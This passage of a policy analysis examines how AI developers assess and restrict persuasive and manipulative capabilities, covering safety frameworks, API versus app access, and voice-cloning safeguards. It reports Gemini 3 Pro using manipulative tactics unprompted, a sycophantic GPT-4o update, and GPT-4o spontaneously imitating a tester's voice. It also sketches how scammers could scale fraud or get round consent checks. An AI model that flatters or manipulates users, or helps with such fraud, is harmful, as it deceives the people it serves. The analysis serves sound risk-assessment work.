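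OpenAI's revised framework limits its tracked categories to risks that meet certain criteria, including that the harm is measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Propaganda usually works slowly, and people can answer it, expose it or change their minds again. OpenAI therefore treated persuasion as a problem for its usage rules and for wider society, rather than as a reason to hold back a model.

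This changed both the timing and the target of OpenAI's controls. Under the old framework, a High rating would have stopped a release to everyone, including honest customers. Now OpenAI acts against particular users, and only once it notices what they are doing. Honest customers lose much less, which helps with the fourth premise in the case for restriction. However, some harm may happen before OpenAI detects it, and a campaign of individually harmless posts may escape notice.

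An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought this reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more ambiguous danger than help with a chemical attack or hacking. The same article mentions good evidence for the second point. In research from Cornell and MIT, conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A model that did this unusually well would also score highly on a test of persuasion, so a release rule based on that score would withhold it.

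Other experts disagreed. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a specialist in AI ethics, argued that the change ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Her objection also applies to most of the experiments in the previous section, which report averages for adults who signed up for online studies. A modest average can hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people.

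Another objection is that usage rules and public debate may cope with a better propaganda writer, but would do little against a model that could make almost anyone act against their own interests, which was OpenAI's own definition of Critical. The harm might also be irreversible. People can correct a false belief if they come to doubt it, but a sufficiently persuasive system could persuade them not to doubt it, or convince the public and the developer's own staff that the system was safe. On this view, a developer should start measuring persuasion long before a model nears that level, because afterwards might be too late.

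No published experiment comes close to showing such an ability, and most of the models' effect in the debating experiments had worn off some months later. These findings support OpenAI's decision not to block releases over persuasion in 2025, but they are a weaker reason to stop measuring it. Testing is a small burden on a developer compared with delaying a model, and without regular tests it would be hard to notice if the next generation were very different.

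Text-based models now outperform world champion debaters, so they exceed the "typical human writing" standard for OpenAI's Medium level. Whether any would count as High is debatable, because changing opinion across a country also takes an audience, and the evidence on attention suggests that getting people to listen is harder than persuading them. The 2023 framework would have required the Safety Advisory Group to settle this question before each release, but the 2025 framework does not require anyone to consider it.

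### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company said it had developed a new set of evaluations, including studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

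Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, in April. The framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the manipulation level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

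Google DeepMind's definition is narrower than OpenAI's category in several respects. It excludes occasional successes and large effects on trivial choices. The influence has to come through interaction with the model, so the definition fits a chatbot that talks people into a ruinous investment better than a model that writes thousands of posts for human propagandists to publish. The definition also requires a harmful result. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company's framework concentrates on harm in the outcome rather than harm in the process, a distinction drawn by El-Sayed and colleagues. A model that constantly tried to frighten or shame people, but with little success, would stay below the threshold.

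The definition contains no numbers, so "substantially" could mean five points on an opinion scale or fifty, and "severe" is just as open to interpretation. Google DeepMind describes the threshold as exploratory and expects that it may change considerably as research develops.

The company also sets lower "alert thresholds", which are meant to show when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. After an alert, staff examine the model more closely and plan a response. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached the alert threshold for hacking. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the existing test, so staff gave it 13 more realistic ones that simulated complete attacks. It solved none of these from start to finish, and Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the critical level. The company continued to apply safeguards against hacking as a precaution.

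To test for manipulation, the company recruited 610 people in the UK online for a study of Gemini 3 Pro. Some chatted with a model that was told to persuade them of a particular position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read cards with common arguments for or against the position. Researchers recorded how much participants' opinions changed and whether they were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition.

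Google DeepMind used an odds ratio to compare people who chatted with the model to people who read cards. If 30 of 100 people who chatted with the model signed a petition, the odds of signing would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. If 20 of 100 card readers signed, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio would be about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the chat had no advantage over the cards.

On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people significantly more than the cards did. The study found no significant difference between the two models. The results were not close to the alert thresholds, and the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level. The company's written results do not state how large an effect would have triggered the alert, so outsiders cannot easily judge how far below the threshold the model was.

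The study was a clear improvement on OpenAI's tests because it used real people, whole conversations and some measure of behaviour. But it was small, with 421 people in the chat condition and 189 in the card condition. If about half of people sign a petition anyway, a study with groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of around 12 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Even a fairly large increase in persuasiveness from one Gemini model to the next could go unnoticed. The participants were also all in the UK, and Akbulut and colleagues' later results from India were quite different.

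A second, automated test counted how often the models used manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when instructed only to help a simulated user reach a decision. This did not affect the release, because the threshold concerns deliberate misuse and Google DeepMind saw no sign that the extra tactics made the model more effective. The company said it would continue to monitor the behaviour and look into further safeguards. For ordinary users, though, a model that manipulates without being asked is arguably a more immediate concern than one that a swindler has to instruct.

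Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. This is useful evidence about crude misuse, but it is little evidence about requests that look innocent, such as one for a well-reasoned op-ed that a campaign later publishes under the name of an invented nurse.

Google DeepMind has since expanded its assessment. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about fifteen pages to harmful manipulation, more than to either hacking or CBRN weapons. But its tests of safeguards against misuse have separate parts for hacking and for weapons, and none for manipulation. Google sells Argon commercially, so under its own rules it must have judged either that the model was below the manipulation threshold or that the remaining risk was acceptable.

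### What happens above the threshold

Google DeepMind could still release a Gemini model that reached the threshold, but it would first develop safeguards, which might include safety training, monitoring, action against abusive accounts and identity checks. It would then test the safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would have to approve the case before any external release.

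In this assessment, the framework treats small, private deployments as potentially much less risky than large, public ones. It also allows low-risk access for a few trusted testers before the full assessment is complete. The company can therefore restrict or stage access to make a model's risk acceptable, but the framework does not require it to do so for manipulation risks.

Google recently staged access to a model because of a different risk, hacking. Franzen (2026) reported in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that only selected cybersecurity defenders could use the model when Google announced it in October 2026. The company wanted to gather feedback and improve its safeguards first. Thirteen days later, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that developers, businesses and consumers could use it too. Staging is easier to organise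 for hacking because the people who defend computer systems are an obvious group to admit first, and they can use the model to find weaknesses before attackers do. It is less clear who the equivalent group would be for persuasion.

Google DeepMind also considers what other companies have released. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. This applies the third premise in the case for restriction to release decisions. How much risk a release adds depends on how many people would otherwise switch to a rival's model. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters would use a new Gemini model if they could. If 900 of them would otherwise do the same damage with a rival's model, the release adds only the harm done by the other 100. If only 300 would switch, it adds the harm done by 700. The two models are equally capable in both cases,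 so comparing their capabilities is not enough to determine the added risk.

If several companies follow the rule, once one developer releases a manipulative model with weak safeguards, each of the others can argue that its own release makes little difference. Each argument may be correct on its own, but the combined result is that no company restricts its model. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of the problem, writing that its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

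OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". But a developer that ignored its rivals could deny a useful model to honest customers while swindlers used a competitor's. A reasonable compromise would be to require evidence that misusers do switch to rival models, not merely that they could.

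Google DeepMind and OpenAI share much of their reasoning about persuasion. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of a manipulative model's weights, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society has ways of defending itself. OpenAI gave much the same reasons for removing persuasion from its framework, but Google DeepMind concluded that the risk was still worth measuring, even if it called for less strict safeguards.

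### Other developers and the EU Code

Other American developers have given persuasion less attention in their frameworks. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but it made no commitments about them because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not persuasion. xAI set no release threshold for persuasion in 2025, but it ran OpenAI's MakeMeSay test on its Grok 4 model after OpenAI had stopped using the framework the test was designed for.

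European law has since given most of these companies a common reason to assess the risk. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this group. Companies can show that they meet these duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Goldman and Kahn reported that while experts were drafting the code, some members of the European Parliament feared that testing for disinformation and threats to democracy would become voluntary. In the final version, every signatory to the Safety and Security chapter must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of CBRN weapons, hacking and loss of human control over AI.

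The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or a few people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition is broader than Google DeepMind's threshold because it can cover propaganda that reaches people who never talk to the model. The Code particularly emphasises long conversations and influence that people don't notice.

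Signatories to the Code must work out how their model could cause such harm, evaluate it, and define measurable levels of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must also explain which levels they consider acceptable and leave a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, they must act, which can mean adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. Each company proposes its own threshold for persuasiveness because the Code does not set one, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally persuasive models.

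The Code lists staged access as one of several possible safeguards, along with filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and training a model to refuse certain requests. Its examples of staged access are limiting API access to vetted users, widening access gradually based on monitoring after release, and not publishing a model's weights at first. Signatories must choose measures appropriate to the risk, but none has to choose staged access, and the Code does not link it specifically to manipulation.

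OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's whole General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework, so it has now agreed to assess harmful manipulation in Europe after dropping the category itself. If a signatory found the risk too high, it could restrict the API to vetted customers while keeping its app open to everyone, or it could leave access unchanged and rely on monitoring and refusals.

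## Why a developer might allow a consumer product but not an API

A developer that keeps its app open but withholds the API is relying on the second premise in the case for restriction, that API access would add harm beyond what the remaining forms of access allow. The app and the API can use the same model, so a message written through the API need not be more persuasive than one copied from the app. Any extra danger would come from what the API lets people do with the messages.

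### What an API adds to a campaign

Suppose a swindler sells a worthless investment to people he meets on a messaging service. If he has only the ChatGPT app, he must paste each target's message into it, ask for a reply and copy the reply back. If this takes a minute, he can answer 480 messages in an eight-hour day. If each target sends 20 messages a day, he can keep 24 conversations going.

With an API, a short program does the copying. It collects each incoming message, adds the earlier conversation and the swindler's instructions, sends everything to the model and posts the reply. A thousand targets would need 20,000 replies a day, or about 14 a minute. OpenAI charges by the token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model from September 2026, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.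 If each request contains 3,000 tokens and each reply 100, a day's replies cost about $7, plus a few dollars if the model reasons before it answers.

The program also needn't wait for the target to write first. Since October 2026, OpenAI has let API customers schedule recurring tasks for an AI agent, which can also plan its own follow-ups. Since November, any organisation using the API can have a voice model make phone calls, at $0.05 a minute plus the cost of any other model it relies on. In OpenAI's consumer app, ChatGPT, the personal agent (which OpenAI calls a "dot") can text its user without being asked, but OpenAI does not let it text anyone else.

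A smaller advantage of the API is greater control over the persona. Anyone can ask ChatGPT to write as a retired engineer who made a fortune in copper, but an API customer can put the persona in the system prompt, where it applies to every reply, and have a program give each target a different one. A swindler can hide that a machine wrote the words by pasting them into a message, but the API lets him hide it in a live conversation that no human is following. The program can answer a target who writes at three in the morning, after a delay chosen to look natural.

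The API also makes it harder for the developer to tell who is talking to whom. Customers can label each request with a code for the end user who sent it, and in June 2026 OpenAI gave them a dashboard showing blocked requests by code. This helps an honest business find a person who is abusing its chatbot. But the swindler is himself the customer, the end users are his victims, and he can make up the codes. The volume of messages doesn't identify him either, because a thousand conversations with strangers under assumed names would look odd on a consumer account, but for an API customer a thousand conversations with strangers may just be customer service.

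OpenAI stopped offering self-service fine-tuning through its API to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. This probably makes little difference to persuasion, because fine-tuning on persuasive chats had no detectable benefit in the *Science* experiments.

The API adds little for someone who wants to fill a forum with comments. One person can ask ChatGPT for 20 comments at a time and, at one request a minute, collect 1,200 in an hour, which is more than a modest network of fake accounts could post without attracting attention. The API adds much more for someone who wants to hold many conversations at once, and conversations were also the more persuasive format in the *Science* study. The second premise is therefore stronger for fraud that relies on a separate conversation with each victim than for mass-posted propaganda.

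In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex but held it back from the API until April 24, saying that "API deployments require different safeguards". The delay is evidence that OpenAI saw particular risks in the API, but not that persuasion was one of them, since the company had done extra testing for hacking and biology.

### Deep research in ChatGPT and the API

The same arrangement lasted longer for deep research, an OpenAI tool that took a user's question, searched the web for 5 to 30 minutes and wrote a report with citations. For nearly five months in 2025, OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT but not through the API.

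OpenAI widened access in steps, according to its *Introducing deep research* (2025). On February 2, only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive personal plan, could use the tool, with a limit of 100 queries a month. The next day, OpenAI added that it had rated the model Medium risk and would keep testing and monitoring the "limited release". It expected to admit subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan in about a month if the safety checks continued to meet its standards, and did so on February 25. Free users got five queries a month in April.

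OpenAI staged access to the tool and made safety checks a condition for widening it. But it also said that the tool needed a great deal of computing power and that higher limits would come with a cheaper version. A company short of computing power, with no safety worries, might have chosen much the same schedule.

OpenAI published the tool's safety card when Plus subscribers got access. The current version of the card does not discuss an API release, so it does not explain why there was none.

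The card's argument that deep research was too slow, costly and limited for mass persuasion would have been weaker for an API. Each query would be just as slow, but a program could run many at once, and the low monthly limit would disappear. After the API opened, customers on the lowest paid tier could send up to 500 requests and use up to 200,000 tokens a minute, according to OpenAI's *o3-deep-research*, the developer page for the larger version. The token limit matters more, because one query can use tens of thousands of tokens. At about 83,000 tokens per query, a customer could run roughly 140 queries an hour, more than a Pro subscriber could run in a month when the tool launched.

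A low monthly limit is also poor protection against someone who cares about a few targets rather than a mass audience. In the card's privacy section, OpenAI warned that deep research could make it easier to assemble and misuse scattered information about a person, such as their address, family and relationships. It trained the model to refuse such requests and added a blocklist. The model scored 0.96 out of 1 on 55 handwritten privacy tests and 0.98 on 200 computer-generated ones, while a version that OpenAI labelled "rails free" scored 0.69 and 0.78. If a swindler got past these safeguards, 100 queries a month would let him study 100 wealthy people, and he wouldn't mind waiting half an hour for each report, so the app would be almost as useful to him as the API.

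OpenAI opened API access to deep research in late June. The changelog dates the release June 24, but the two models, based on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, are dated June 26. OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3* told customers they could now "programmatically trigger deep research" from their own software and listed the prices. It didn't mention persuasion or give a safety reason for opening the API then. The Decoder's short report, *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*, gives no safety reason either. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April, but the order of events doesn't show that one decision led to the other.

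The API version gave customers more control as well as higher limits. In ChatGPT, a second model asks the user follow-up questions and rewrites the request before the research begins. OpenAI's programming guide, *Deep research*, says the API leaves out both steps unless the customer builds them. The API also let customers connect the model to their own files. The guide's safety advice is mostly about attackers who hide instructions in web pages to steal a customer's data. In one of its examples, a sales agent reads a company's customer records and searches the web for information on each potential buyer. The guide explains how to stop outsiders from stealing those records, but not how to stop the company from using them to manipulate the buyers.

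OpenAI later scheduled both API models for shutdown on July 23, 2026, about a year after launch. It told customers in an email, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, that it was retiring a group of older models to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. API customers can still run long research tasks, because OpenAI has let them request longer web searches from its newer models since May 2026.

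### The price of a report

Price would be a reason to withhold the API only if API queries were much cheaper than queries in the app. In *Exploring OpenAI's deep research API model o4-mini-deep-research*, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, published an itemised bill for a single API query. He asked the smaller version to find every surviving orchestrion, a mechanical instrument that imitates an orchestra, and it found 19.

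The query used 60,506 input tokens at $2 per million and 22,883 output tokens at $8 per million, which cost about 30 cents. The model also made 77 search calls at a cent each and used a code execution tool for 3 cents, bringing the total to $1.10. The larger version charged five times as much per token, so the same usage would have cost about $2.32.

ChatGPT subscribers paid by the month. When Plus subscribers got access in February, Willison noted that they had 10 queries for $20, while Pro subscribers now had 120 for $200. The limits rose again in April, partly because OpenAI began using a cheaper version of the model for some queries.

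| Route | Date | Price | Monthly limit | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pro | February 2, 2025 | $200 a month | 100 | $2.00 |
| ChatGPT Plus | February 25, 2025 | $20 a month | 10 | $2.00 |
| ChatGPT Pro | February 25, 2025 | $200 a month | 120 | $1.67 |
| ChatGPT Plus | April 24, 2025 | $20 a month | 25 | $0.80 |
| ChatGPT Pro | April 24, 2025 | $200 a month | 250 | $0.80 |
| API, smaller version | October 2025 | By use | No monthly query limit | $1.10 (Willison's query) |
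| API, larger version | October 2025 | By use | No monthly query limit | $2.32 (same usage) |

The app's prices are calculated as if subscribers used every query and got nothing else from ChatGPT. Even so, by the time the API opened, a subscriber who used the full allowance paid less per report than Willison did. API queries could also cost far more than Willison's. One customer on OpenAI's developer forum reported using about a million input and a million output tokens on each of three questions, which would cost $50 per question at the larger version's prices, before search fees.

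The app and the API differ much more in labour and visibility than in price. With $10,000, a campaign could have bought about 4,300 reports through the API at $2.32 each, using one account and a program that works through a list of queries. At the app's launch prices, the same money would have bought a month of 50 Pro subscriptions, which together included 5,000 reports. But someone would have had to manage 50 accounts and start 5,000 queries by hand. If each query took three minutes to start and save, that would be 250 hours of work. OpenAI might also have noticed 50 accounts researching the same subject.

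A campaign may not need thousands of reports, however, because it can commission one and have a cheap model turn it into thousands of messages. Suppose the report is 10,000 tokens long and GPT-6 Luna reads all of it before writing each 400-token message. Each message would cost 0.1 cents for input and 0.02 cents for output, so 10,000 different messages would cost about $12. OpenAI's discount for repeated input would lower the total to about $3 if it applied to the whole report, though any hidden reasoning would add to the cost.

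The campaign in this example uses the expensive model to gather evidence and the cheap one to write. The cheap model may write almost as persuasively, since extra computing power in pre-training made little difference in the *Science* experiments. Facts and evidence helped more, and a research report contains plenty of both. Withholding one model's API therefore achieves little if people can get its reports from the app and use another model's API to rewrite them.

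In May 2025, a month before OpenAI opened its own API, Willison found that the search company Perplexity was already selling a similar tool through an API. He calculated that one example query cost 53 cents. He did not compare how persuasive the two companies' reports were, but a campaign that mainly wanted automated research could buy it without waiting for OpenAI.

### What misusers and users can do in the app

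Some covert campaigns manage with consumer accounts, and OpenAI has banned ChatGPT accounts that belonged to influence operations. Getting an audience is difficult, and a campaign with 50 convincing fake profiles can post only so much before the platform is likely to detect it. The app can easily produce that much text. An API would help such a campaign mainly by letting it automate replies to people who respond to its posts.

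An operator can also partly automate the app with software that controls a web browser and types the prompts. This is slower and less reliable than an API, and the developer can look for signs of it. Subscriptions that include API credits also reduce the difference between the two routes. Since October 2026, OpenAI has offered some Pro and Business subscribers up to $500 a month in free API credits, which would pay for about 400,000 messages at the prices in the example above. A developer that wants its app to be the safer route has to consider what else it gives to app subscribers.

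A consumer app can have harmful effects even when nobody is misusing it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it called "overly flattering or agreeable" (Fortune, 2025). AI researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Experts said that it had no easy fix and affected the whole industry.

OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before the update was released. The company had no test for sycophancy at the time, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. Its other evaluations were positive, and so were its A/B tests, in which some users try a new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI decided that the testers' impressions were not enough to stop the release. This suggests a weakness in how developers improve consumer products, because a test of what users like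 can favour a flattering model if users like being flattered.

Some users had also become attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. VentureBeat still called it a fan favourite when OpenAI announced that it would remove the chat version from the API.

This attachment involved almost none of what an API adds. No outside customer had written a persona, no program was working through a list of targets, and users knew that they were talking to an AI. It grew out of the model's personality and repeated conversations, both of which an app can offer. Attachment is not the same as persuasion, and many people may have enjoyed GPT-4o without changing any important belief. But OpenAI has linked emotional reliance to some of the influence operations it has detected, and people plausibly take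 advice more readily from a chatbot they are fond of. This would matter most in the companion and romance settings that Akbulut and colleagues listed as unstudied.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with no immediate change to the API. A business customer that asked whether its own software would stop working learned from an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026) that Microsoft's cloud service had a separate timetable. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the API version that followed ChatGPT's own GPT-4o closed four days after the app's version. But OpenAI is keeping two other versions in the API until January 14, 2027. Unlike deep research, which opened in the app before the API, GPT-4o stayed in the API after leaving the app, so a company that sold AI companions could have kept using it for most of a year. A developer that wanted to end unhealthy attachments to a model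 would therefore have to close the API too.

### The developer's own power to persuade

When a developer withholds an API, it keeps the model's persuasive ability for its own products, and it has more ways to use that ability than any API customer. It controls the model's post-training, and differences in post-training may explain why one version of GPT-4o was noticeably more persuasive than another in the *Science* experiments. It also writes the app's system prompt, stores users' past conversations, and can compare versions to see which one users respond to. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* observes that small changes to an AI's character can reshape conversations, relationships and possibly behaviour. Developers are still learning how to make that character consistent.

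There is some evidence that a developer would struggle to use this power for covert political persuasion. The hidden arguments that Velez and colleagues tested barely changed opinions and made the assistant seem more biased. But the experiment covered only one political issue, basic income. A company has a more obvious interest in persuading its users to keep talking, upgrade their subscriptions or buy from a partner. These subjects come up more naturally in an app than basic income does, and users may be less alert to bias when choosing between two brands of headphones.

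OpenAI has promised not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, which would rule out secretly telling the model to favour a candidate. The promise would not have prevented the flattering update, which changed the model itself, apparently by accident. OpenAI's test for emotional support is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT. The company worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on ways to evaluate long conversations, and announced an advisory group on mental health and young people. Most API customers are likely to take less care than this. However, OpenAI chose the test, recruited the experts and decides whether ChatGPT passes.

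Outsiders can check a developer's work more easily if they have an API. Experiments with tens of thousands of participants need software that can start conversations, vary the instructions and record every reply, which a researcher cannot do at that scale with a ChatGPT subscription. If OpenAI had never offered GPT-4o through an API, the public would probably know much less about how persuasive it was. A developer that withholds an API from other customers can reduce the loss of outside scrutiny by giving researchers access, provided it doesn't decide which results they may publish.

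Whether withholding an API makes people safer depends partly on who is most likely to manipulate them. Thousands of anonymous scammers are hard to find and sue, so there is a good case for denying them automation even if the developer keeps it. The developer is a single, well-known company that regulators and journalists can watch, so its power is easier to check, but one of its decisions can affect every user at once. Withholding the API doesn't reduce that risk, so a developer that says its model is too persuasive for customers to automate should let outsiders test what the same model does in its own app.

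## Limited access to voice cloning

Speech models are a clear example of restricting one function instead of withholding a whole API. OpenAI lets any API customer generate speech from text in a ready-made voice, but only selected customers can copy a particular person's voice.

### How a recording becomes a voice

In *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), OpenAI explained how its voice cloning model, Voice Engine, works. The model learns from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make when saying a given text. To copy someone's voice, it needs 15 seconds of their speech and a transcript. It then starts with random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result sounds like that person saying something new.

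Voice cloning uses the recording as an input and doesn't change the model, so a developer can't prevent it by withholding fine-tuning. OpenAI's ready-made voices work the same way, except that professional actors recorded the samples. The practical difference between a product with preset voices and a cloning product is who may supply the recording. Cloning is therefore unusually easy to withhold from a hosted model, since the developer only has to refuse customers' recordings.

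A model can still clone a voice despite restrictions on access. In one test of GPT-4o, the model shouted "No" mid-conversation and continued in a realistic copy of the tester's voice, according to Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem.

### Why ordinary words can deceive

Like the invented nurse's account, a cloned voice deceives people about who is speaking. A text filter would have no reason to block an ordinary sentence like "I've been in an accident." The sentence deceives a grandmother because she hears it in her grandson's voice, so the caller hardly needs to argue.

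In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman (2025), director of technology policy at the American non-profit product tester Consumer Reports, gave the US Senate several accounts of scam calls in which the caller sounded like a relative. One person with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence believed a caller who sounded like a nephew and knew family details. Another went to the bank for $5,000 and was so certain of the grandson's voice that they didn't believe the teller who said it was a scam.

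These accounts don't establish that the callers used AI. Swindlers posed as relatives in trouble long before cloning existed, and some could roughly imitate a young voice. NBC Miami reported that there is little research on how often audio scams involve AI. The accounts are better evidence that a familiar voice overcomes suspicion than that cloning has made such scams more common.

### From Voice Engine to custom voices

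OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and initially used it only with voices it had chosen. The model powered ChatGPT's voice mode from September 2023 and an API with six preset voices from November. Late that year, OpenAI also began testing cloning privately with a few partners. It announced the trial in March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*. Edwards (2024) reported in *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won't Release the Tech Yet* that the company had planned a pilot programme in which developers could sign up for the API, but scaled it back after further considering the ethics.

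The partners had to get explicit, informed consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI monitored their use and added a watermark, a hidden signal in the audio that software can detect. OpenAI thought any broad release should also include a check that speakers were knowingly adding their voices, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

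Computing costs could explain the staged release of deep research as well as safety could, but OpenAI said it was cautious with Voice Engine because of the potential for misuse. Limiting access also meant that fewer people could benefit from the tool, and some of the partners' uses were valuable. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had made for school.

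OpenAI opened custom voices to "eligible customers" in December 2025, about 20 months after announcing the trial. In its guide to custom voices, OpenAI tells customers to ask the sales team about eligibility but doesn't list the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much it selects customers for safety and how much for commercial value.

An eligible customer uploads two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence consenting to OpenAI's use of the voice to make a synthetic one, and the upload fails if the speaker changes any of the wording. The other is a voice sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy. The system rejects the request if the voices in the two recordings don't match. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices and can't use OpenAI's zero-retention arrangement when creating them.

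The guide doesn't mention a no-go list. The consent check makes one less necessary, since a president would have to read the consent sentence himself before anyone could clone his voice. A list would still help if someone used a clone from another service to read the sentence.

Since October 2026, any API customer has also been able to create a voice by describing it in writing, with details such as accent, age, pitch and hoarseness. OpenAI forbids requests for children's voices or imitations of a named person. Customers can't supply a recording, so they can't directly copy the voice of, for example, a stranger's grandson. But they can create up to 100 voices and keep the one that sounds most like him. On a bad phone line, the voice of a frightened young man with roughly the right accent might be enough to convince a grandparent. The feature may give every API customer a weaker version of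 the voice cloning that OpenAI restricts.

### GPT-Live-1 and its late API

In July 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Live-1, a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time. It was available in ChatGPT, with nine preset voices, but not through the API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says the product is for conversation, "not voice impersonation", and has safeguards against imitating real people. OpenAI promises API access "soon".

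The GPT‑Live‑1 API followed 64 days later, on September 10, and OpenAI did not attribute the delay to impersonation. *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) says the company had concentrated on features that let developers customise the model, and gives no safety reason for the gap. Testers examined impersonation, scams and manipulation for OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), and found that the model already complied with OpenAI's policy on voice cloning and impersonation before the company added further safeguards. The card doesn't mention holding back an API.

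During those two months, developers could still use GPT-Realtime-2, an earlier OpenAI voice model, as The Batch's *AI Overviews Land Google In Hot Water* noted at the time. The next version, GPT-Live-1.1, reached ChatGPT in October and the API on November 19, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. Releasing voice models in the app first may simply be OpenAI's normal practice.

When GPT-Live-1 reached the API, customers who wanted to clone a voice still had to apply through OpenAI's sales team. An ordinary customer can now use a program to phone a thousand people in one of OpenAI's preset voices, but can't make it imitate a relative of each person. OpenAI has also watermarked supported GPT-Live audio since July 31 and offers a public tool that detects the watermark.

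### Microsoft's consent rules

Microsoft had already restricted voice cloning by 2021. VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches Custom Neural Voice in limited access* (2021) reports that the company compared a speaker's recorded statement with the training recordings. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Limited Access*, customers must register, and only those who work directly with a Microsoft account team qualify. They may use a voice only for purposes Microsoft has approved. They must also get written permission from the speaker, tell users that the voice is synthetic and give them a way to report problems.

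Microsoft's personal voice service also requires registration and a recorded statement, in which the speaker must give their own name and the name of the company that will use the voice. OpenAI's sentence names OpenAI but not the customer. If an actor records that sentence for an audiobook publisher, another customer who obtained the file could in principle submit it with a sample of the same actor's voice. With Microsoft's wording, the recording would name the publisher instead of the customer submitting it.

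Both companies accept consent statements as uploaded files, so someone could clone a voice on a service with weaker checks, have the clone read the statement, and upload the recording. How well either company's check works depends partly on what its competitors allow.

### Six companies and one employee's voice

Consumer Reports tested some of those competitors for a March 2025 review, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*. It chose six companies with free or cheap products and a range of safeguards, then tried to clone an employee's voice on each service using publicly available online audio. It succeeded easily with four of the six.

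| Company | Evidence of consent | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar declaration | $5 |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar declaration | Free |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar declaration | Free |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar declaration | Free |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | $1 |
| Descript | Recorded consent statement | Free |

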